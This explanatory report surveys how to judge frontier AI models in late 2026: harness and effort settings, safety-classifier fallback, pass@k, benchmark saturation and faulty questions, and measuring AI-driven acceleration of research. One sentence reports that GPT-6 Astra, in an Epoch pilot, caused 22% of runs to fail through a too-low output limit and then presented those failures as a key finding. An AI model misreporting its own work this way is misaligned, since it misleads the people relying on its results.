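# How good the best AI models are today, and how to judge it

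## Capability, its rate of change and self-improvement as separate questions

The capability of an AI model is what it can do when someone sets it up properly and it tries. Evaluators can't observe capability directly, so they give the model tasks and infer its capability from the scores. People often confuse the question of how capable models are with three others: how fast models are improving, whether the improvement is speeding up, and whether AI itself is causing the speed-up. Answering any one of these four questions doesn't answer the others.

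In this report, a model is a large neural network, trained on text, code, images and other data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A frontier model is one whose results are among the best that any model has reached at the time. In late 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers also hold stronger models that they have not released, so people making claims about "the frontier" have to specify whether they count those. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking a step such as running a program or opening a file, looking at what happened, and then picking the next step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

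The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Testers for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, ran models inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, which programmers use every day. They extended both so that the models could operate graphical programs on a virtual Linux machine, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

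### Performance and capability

A benchmark measures one model's performance on one test under one set of conditions, which can differ from the model's underlying ability. Cognitive scientists have used a similar distinction since Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in 1965. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs, only because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a model that its developer has not yet trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format, yet assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. A model can therefore fail a test despite having the ability, or pass once without it by guessing or memorising the answer.

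In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Making that precise requires, among other things, choosing what counts as success and on which cases. Suppose Kevin is said to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, but the examiner has only Yuan vases to show him. His score is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds resemble each other.

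The other choice is what to count as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network and treat everything else, including the harness, as background conditions of the test. On that view, the same model can fail in one harness and succeed in another without any change in its capability. A company buying a finished product may prefer to count the whole package, which is fine as long as it doesn't attribute the package's results to the network alone.

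The step from score to capability also needs a theory of how the two relate, as Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out. The simplest theory, which most benchmarks adopt without mentioning it, comes from human testing:

score = true ability + random error

Random errors average out over enough questions, but many of the errors in testing AI models are not random. Jo and Wilson list rephrasings of the question, sampling settings and surrounding text as things that push a score systematically in one direction, and asking more questions under the same conditions does not remove this bias. Other theories weight questions by how difficult they are and how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Under those theories, two models with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

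### Four questions

C(t) is capability at date t, on some stated scale. The level is the current value of C, the rate of change is how much C rises per year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. The curve of C(t) shows all three, but it doesn't show what caused an acceleration.

Two invented developers make the point. The scores are points on an imaginary scale.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
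|---|---|---|
| Score two years ago | 150 | 100 |
| Score one year ago | 152 | 106 |
| Score now (level) | 154 | 118 |
| Gain over the past year (rate) | 2 | 12 |
| Change in the yearly gain (acceleration) | none | up from 6 to 12 |
| Growth in computing power for training | the same in both years | doubled, then quadrupled |
| Share of research that its models do | about half in both years | almost none |

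A is far ahead of B but hardly improving, while B is gaining six times as fast. At their present rates, B would need more than three and a half years to close the 36-point gap, but if B's yearly gain kept doubling, B would pass A before the end of the second year. So "who is better?" and "who will be better?" have different answers here.

If B had scored 94 two years ago, its current level and rate of improvement would be the same, but there would be no acceleration. The scores also don't show what caused the acceleration. B gains 6 points for each doubling of computing power, so one doubling in the first year and two in the second account for all of its gains. But if B's computing power had doubled only once in the second year, and its models had taken over much of the research and produced the other 6 points, every score in the table would be the same. Telling these explanations apart requires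 checking how much computing power B used and who did the research.

AI models can become more capable with or without self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats capability as depending on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model) and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given capability). More chips raise capability without any help from AI. Self-improvement works by raising efficiency, as better models help to find better algorithms, which produce better models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise lists self-improvement as one source of faster progress, alongside larger training runs, more copies of a model at work and more computation per answer.

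Cunningham and colleagues fairly complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. It can mean that AI contributes to AI research, as most technologies contribute to their own improvement; that AI can replace human researchers at equal cost; or that progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds the same two inputs fixed when defining a software-driven explosion. Meeting either of the first two conditions doesn't guarantee the third. A developer whose models do half of its research could easily see no acceleration if new ideas were getting harder to find, or if the research kept waiting on some step that the models couldn't do.

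Evaluators can separate these questions in practice, at least with access to a company's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the testing organisation METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and concluded from other evidence that most of the speed-up was due to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported.

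### Good compared with what

A capability level also has to be compared with something. The easiest comparison is with an earlier model, and many benchmarks are built for it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as one reason why scores can rise rapidly while the economic effect of AI grows more slowly, since a test that separates this year's model from last year's may not show whether either could do anyone's job.

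A typical professional is the natural standard for that. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare each piece of AI work with a paid freelancer's version, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good. The best expert in a field is a much higher standard, and the one that matters for new science. People often switch between the two standards. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023, specialists with doctorates averaged 65% and the best model 39%; frontier models passed the specialists within about a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Passing the average specialist on exam questions did not put the models above the best scientist on a research problem.

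Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists and were not allowed to use search engines or ask a colleague. In a hospital, several specialists who can do both would see such a patient, and the study did not compare the AI with a team like that.

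How AI compares with humans depends as much on the time limit as on which people are tested. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents at the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. "Human level" is therefore close to meaningless without knowing who the people were, how expert they were, and what tools and time they had. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) calls for every human baseline to state these details.

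### Why the answer is a profile

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The research group Epoch AI gave the same model ordinary tasks from its own office. Hong and colleagues found that it met 65% of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, which they count as a failed task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under study.

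The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 top Epoch's capability index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them with four other models and found that neither met the employee standard. Older results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are similarly uneven. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

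Researchers call this jaggedness, and they don't agree on a single explanation. Part of the reason is probably that developers can check some kinds of work more easily than others. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that gains will concentrate where answers are easy to verify, as in much of mathematics and coding. The Epoch results are consistent with this, since the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

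*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a different account, in which models lack particular abilities that people have. One is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A student who gets a D works harder or changes method. In the paper's chess endgame example, Claude Code appeared to lack that kind of self-correction, even though it had feedback and tools. The paper acknowledges that a later release may fix any given example, but its point about human expectations is more durable. We expect someone who can do olympiad mathematics to be able to read a clock, because the two go together in humans, but that expectation is badly unreliable for models.

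An accurate statement of a system's capability therefore gives a separate level for each kind of task. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated such profiles for six Google and OpenAI systems along eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level but had very similar profiles, strongest in stored knowledge, language and social cognition. A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, can rank such systems well enough but cannot show their relative strengths across tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the method behind Epoch's index, acknowledges that the meaning of a score of 3 is unclear.

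### Which decision needs which answer

Someone deciding whether to buy or deploy a model needs to know only how capable it is now at the job in question. Epoch, for example, dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The model's failures at graphic design and the speed of progress had no bearing on the decision.

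Judging present misuse risk also requires knowing the model's current level of capability. But a safety assessor needs evidence that the model can't do something, which is much harder to get than the evidence a buyer needs that it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that results depend so heavily on the prompt and the test examples that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system is unable to do a dangerous task. An attacker may also have a better harness than the tester, and so get the model to do a task it failed in testing.

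Planning ahead requires knowing how fast capability is improving. A rule that takes two years to come into force has to cover models that don't exist yet, and if the rate of improvement is itself rising, projecting the current rate forward will underestimate what those models can do. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that how quickly progress accelerates determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase.

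Rules about runaway AI development need to consider what is causing progress to speed up. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress with two conditions, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, progress must be running, or the company must expect it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Developer B would meet the first condition but not the second.

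Acceleration that comes from buying chips should fade when the buying slows, but acceleration that comes from AI speeding up its own development might not. Outsiders can't tell the two apart from published scores, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how much of their research AI performs and, separately, how they allocate their computing power.

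These dependencies set the order of work. An evaluator first decides which model to test, in which harness, and how much reasoning to allow per answer. The evaluator then chooses the tests: questions with known answers, tasks where a computer runs the model's work to see if it functions, tasks sorted by how long they take a person, work that professionals judge, and problems nobody had solved. Each score must pass a check for leaked answers, cheating and error before it goes into any combined index. The evaluator estimates the rate of change next, because it is a difference between capability levels and is affected by the errors in both. Self-improvement comes after that because assessing it requires evidence from inside the companies. A verdict on the best models of December 2026 must draw on all these steps.

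## Deciding which model is tested, and under what conditions

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 99.9%, 62.7% and 17.5% for the same model on the same puzzle benchmark. The testers changed only the harness and the effort setting, which controls how much the model may reason before it answers. Readers therefore can't interpret a GPT-6 Astra score on ARC-AGI-3 without knowing which harness and effort setting produced it.

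*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the scores in launch announcements, has a compact way of putting this:

score = f(model, settings, harness, scoring)

Changing any of the four can change the score. Scoring includes how many attempts the model gets. For the models of late 2026, safeguards and budget also matter, because safeguards may route some questions to a different model and a tester can now spend thousands of dollars on a single benchmark run. An evaluator has to settle all of these before starting, and the right choices depend on who needs the answer.

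### Which version

In April 2026 Anthropic's strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So for about two months Anthropic had a stronger model than any it offered to the public.

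A buyer only needs to know about released models, and anyone can repeat a test of those. Someone worried about what a developer's staff or a thief could do with a model needs to know about the best one that exists, released or not. There is much less evidence about unreleased models. It comes from the developer or from testers the developer invited, and outsiders can't rule out that the developer has a stronger model it hasn't disclosed.

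Even a released model's name can refer to more than one version. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat differs slightly from the one it offers to developers. The company also runs its tests in a research environment or through its API (the interface for programmers), where answers may differ slightly from those ChatGPT users get.

Academic researchers often make the cruder mistake of testing models that are well behind the best anyone can buy. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated January 2022 to April 2026, and had a language model sort the 112,303 results. Of these, 18,574 reported tests of a named model on an applied task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education. For each of these papers, they took the best tested model's score on Epoch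 AI's capability index and subtracted it from the score of the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with enough data. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In papers from early 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

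The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Gringras and Salahshoor found test dates in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could process, and assumed that the tests in the rest took place 180 days before publication. If the real delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index score, it is 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller in those papers because researchers who report dates also choose models more carefully, or because 180 days is too short an estimate for the others. Either way, the model in the typical paper was already out of date when it was tested, and months more passed before the paper was published and read.

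Testing an old model would do little harm if researchers limited their conclusions to that model. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds of doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. In a hypothetical example they consider typical, a team tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, then reports in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract can't know that the result covers just one model under those conditions.

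The pair did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones, so the data don't suggest that researchers with negative findings had picked especially weak models.

### Safeguards and fallback

Fable 5 screens requests with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which testers call fallback. Anthropic said at launch that fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

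Benchmarks contain many more science and security questions than ordinary conversations do, so testers ran into fallback far more often. The lowest rate below comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) and the rest from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

| Test of Fable 5 | Tasks refused or diverted to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | about 8% |
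| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | about 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 100% |

Claude Code, the programming tool that some testers used as a harness, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so a tester who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Testers who used the API got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to send the question to Opus 4.8 or score it as a failure.

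That decision can change a model's score greatly. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. The higher score includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts questions blocked by a safety filter as wrong, so neither measures how much science Fable 5 knows. On Vals AI's overall index, where few questions touched the flagged subjects, the same choice lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

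A tester can also drop the affected tasks. Agents' Last Exam reports a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% on those that Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. Dropping tasks gives a score for a single model, but on a different set of tasks from the one used to test other models.

The score that includes fallback answers is the most useful one for a buyer, because it measures what the buyer will get, at least until Anthropic retunes the classifiers. It is nearly useless for a safety assessor, because the classifiers hide the abilities most likely to cause harm. The assessor needs a test without safeguards, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. The version OpenAI launched refuses to write such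 attacks, so the score doesn't apply to the product, but the refusals aren't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The problem persisted in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard had excluded the other nine because a fallback model was used on them, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported.

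Astra stays ahead on the 113 tasks that both models completed, but without those nine tasks its lead could easily be half or double what OpenAI announced. OpenAI had earlier published a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and says the new model is 5.2 points better, which would put it at about 64.5%, and Fable 5.2 at about 59%. If Astra got full marks on all nine tasks, removing them would cut its score to about 61.7% and its lead to less than 3 points. If it got nothing on them, removing them would raise its lead to more than 10 points.

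### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a typical successful human needed, so a model that solves a game by blind trial and error scores badly.

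In the summer of 2026 the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the game's record when it grew past 175,000 characters.

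OpenAI changed two settings to match how it runs its models in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history where the official harness would have cut it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games with both set-ups. It calls the original the Standard harness and the one with the provider's memory features the Provider Adapter. The costs below are for the whole run, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

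| Effort setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well at no effort as at the highest setting when its reasoning was preserved, but its score depended heavily on the effort setting when it wasn't. At max effort with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

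When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed the model's 99.9% score in the same row as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. Only Sol's score came from the official Standard harness, so the comparison makes the improvement look bigger than it was. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge jump from 7.8%.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which it thinks measure different things. The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize called Astra's performance meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model is AGI, since the games are small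 and closed, with fixed rules and goals, unlike most of what people do.

A shared harness can still favour one model over another. On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 70.3%. When each model used its own company's memory features, the order reversed, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

Elicitation means setting a model up so that a test shows the best it can do, and poor elicitation can hide most of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's published score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and no tools, which lower it to about 10%. The 10% figure is only a rough illustration, because six of the nine downgrades are estimates and several also swap in an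 older model.

A tester can also give too much help. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code, and the model wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software. For most purposes, the best choice is to test a model in the harness that its users get. When the aim is to compare networks, testers should also run them all in the same minimal harness. A safety assessor should also try the harnesses that a determined attacker might build.

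### How many attempts

On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Evaluators write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance of succeeding every time as pass^k. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, and it is the same for every task and independent between attempts, then

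pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 55.9% of single attempts. If every attempt at every task had that same chance of success, four attempts would have raised the rate to about 96%. The model reached only 68.7%, so its failures were mostly on tasks it kept failing, and more attempts would probably not have helped much.

Counting the best of several attempts makes sense when answers are easy to check. An attacker needs only one working exploit, and a mathematician can throw away failed proofs. Someone who relies on a model for accounts or legal research, and can't check every answer, should care about pass^k, which requires every attempt to be correct. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports.

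### Effort and cost

Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, at "xhigh", it scores 62 and ties with its closest rivals, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out. So on this index, Fable 5.2 is the best model only for people willing to pay for the top setting.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the previous version, Fable 5.1, at five settings. Moving from xhigh to max, the highest setting, raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76, and the score by one point, from 65 to 66. Across the five settings, the score ranged from 58 to 66, and the amount of text the model produced varied elevenfold.

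More effort doesn't always improve a model's score. On a later version of the index, where scores run lower, Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1's best result as 50 points, at xhigh effort rather than max. More effort doesn't always cost more, either. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest runs on ARC-AGI-3 were at max effort in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that thinks longer wastes fewer moves.

Developers follow different rules for which scores they report. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra gives the highest score achieved at any effort level, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores at the highest available effort level, with safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise. Picking the best of several settings after seeing the results gives a slight advantage, because some of the differences between settings are due to luck.

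Cost per task depends on the test and the price list as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 at max effort cost $2.34 per task on the Artificial Analysis index but $17.79 on a test of long office assignments that The Decoder described. Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per index task if Anthropic had not cut the price for rereading stored text.

The best score at any price shows what is possible, so it is the right measure for a single valuable result, such as a proof or a new drug candidate, and for judging what a well-funded attacker could do. For work that a company repeats thousands of times, the best score within a fixed budget is more useful, and it can put a different model first. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 for $4,100, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for $1,500. A budget of $2,000 would cover the Sol run but not the Astra run.

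In November, OpenAI compared Astra at its xhigh setting with Fable 5.2 at max, and announced that Astra scored higher at 5% of the cost. Running Fable at a lower setting would have been cheaper and might have lowered its score only slightly, so the cost gap at equal quality could be much smaller. A fairer comparison would plot score against cost for every setting of both models.

Few researchers report enough for a reader to make such comparisons. Among papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors. A usable score needs at least the following:

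- the exact model version, the date of the test, and whether the tester used the API, a consumer app or the developer's own research environment
- which safeguards were on, how many tasks the model refused or another model answered, and how the tester counted those tasks
- the harness, including the tools it offered and what the model could remember between steps
- the effort setting, and whether the tester chose it before or after seeing the results
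- the number of attempts per task, and whether one success was enough
- the cost per task and any limit on spending
- the version of the benchmark and the number of tasks behind each model's score

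## Tests with known answers, and what they show once models pass them

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so many of the best-known numbers about AI progress come from them. But the strongest models now answer nearly every question correctly on several of these tests, which limits what another high score can show.

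### How the tests are built

A test writer needs very hard questions with certain answers, but the harder a question is, the fewer people can check its answer. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed, according to Scale AI, one of the organisers. The organisers tried the submissions on the leading models of the time and kept those the models got wrong.

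GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen as the hardest from a larger set written by specialists. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, specialists get 65% right, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access. Random guessing would average 25%.

FrontierMath has 338 original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The hardest group, Tier 4, has 43 problems.

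ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, requires no expert knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after an unstated rule has changed them, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to check, but they reward guessing. Only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice. The rest need a short written answer, which a second AI model usually compares with the recorded one. On ARC-AGI-2, every cell of the grid has to be right. For FrontierMath, the model submits a small program that outputs its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and Epoch's software runs the program and awards one point or none. The model can run code while it works and can use up to a million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read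 and write. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model can get full marks for a correct answer reached by a flawed argument.

Testers also have to stop the answers from leaking into training data. GPQA and HLE's 2,500 questions are public, but Scale Labs says HLE's organisers keep another set private to check whether models do better on the questions they could have seen. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and reports scores on the others.

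OpenAI, however, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. In early 2026 that part included 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. With so few problems, the difference could easily be luck, but if OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it had, the model should have done better on those than on the other 20.

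### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

Models went from failing almost all of Tier 4 to solving almost all of it in 14 months.

| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised |

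The early scores were noisy because they rested on few problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts eight that it solved at least once.

Epoch AI revised the test between the third and fourth rows. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch released the corrected version on June 12 and said it dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

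So only 31 of the 50 problems were sound. If all 19 faults caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62% on the original test, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would equal about 61% on a test without faults. This is the most generous assumption for GPT-5.4 Pro, since some of the faults may not have affected any score. Even then, it would have left more than a third of the problems unsolved, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of those.

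OpenAI reported the 97.6% when it launched GPT-6 Astra. That score means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised test. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. An earlier model must therefore have solved the one problem that Astra missed.

### Faulty questions

If a fraction f of a benchmark's recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 1 − f. A benchmark can therefore be saturated at 90% or even lower, and a reader who doesn't know the error rate may mistake the missing points for a weakness in the model.

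HLE is especially prone to this because its organisers kept the questions that models got wrong. Even a very good model is marked wrong when the recorded answer is wrong, so the organisers also kept many faulty questions. Researchers who later audited all 2,500 questions confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models gained only 7 to 10 points on average from the corrections, so many of the revisions can't have affected the scores much. On questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points.

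Grading software can also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three models that had actually solved it, one of them at three effort settings. Each problem was then worth about two percentage points of a model's score.

High scores help us estimate how many faulty questions remain in a test. GPT-6 Astra's best score on GPQA Diamond is 96.3%, so it disagrees with the recorded answer on about seven of the 198 questions. The number of faulty questions could be slightly higher, since a model can pick a wrong recorded option by luck or from memory. On the revised Tier 4, at least one model has matched the recorded answer to each problem. These answers are hard to guess, so few of them are likely to be wrong.

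Using AI to find the faults could introduce a bias, though. Reviewers will look hardest at problems where models disagree with the recorded answer, and may overlook one where the model and the problem's author made the same mistake. Epoch had people check the flagged problems before it changed anything, but that wouldn't catch faults in problems the AI never flagged.

### Upper and lower bounds

A low score on a fair test puts an upper bound on what a model can do. A model that could reliably solve research-level problems like those in Tier 4 would have scored around 60%, even with every faulty problem counted against it. The 5% score in July 2025 therefore shows that no model Epoch had tested by then could do this, at least in Epoch's set-up.

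The argument fails if something other than a lack of ability kept the score down. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 looked like a tight upper bound until OpenAI changed the harness. Vals AI recorded 55.56% for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, counting refusals as failures.

A saturated test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, so its success rate on similar problems is probably between 87% and almost 100%. The test has no harder problems, so the score doesn't measure how Astra would do on them. Two models could both solve 40 of the 41 even if one is already near its limit and the other can do mathematics that no person has managed.

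| Test | Highest score | Model | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.3% | GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis, mid-2026 |

GPQA Diamond no longer separates the strongest models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%, one point, or two questions, behind Astra. The test has 198 questions, so luck alone can move a score by two or three points either way. Flash is Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so it would be surprising if it were really that close to Astra in scientific ability.

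Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose as they had on Tier 4. Ordinary language models scored 0% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3.

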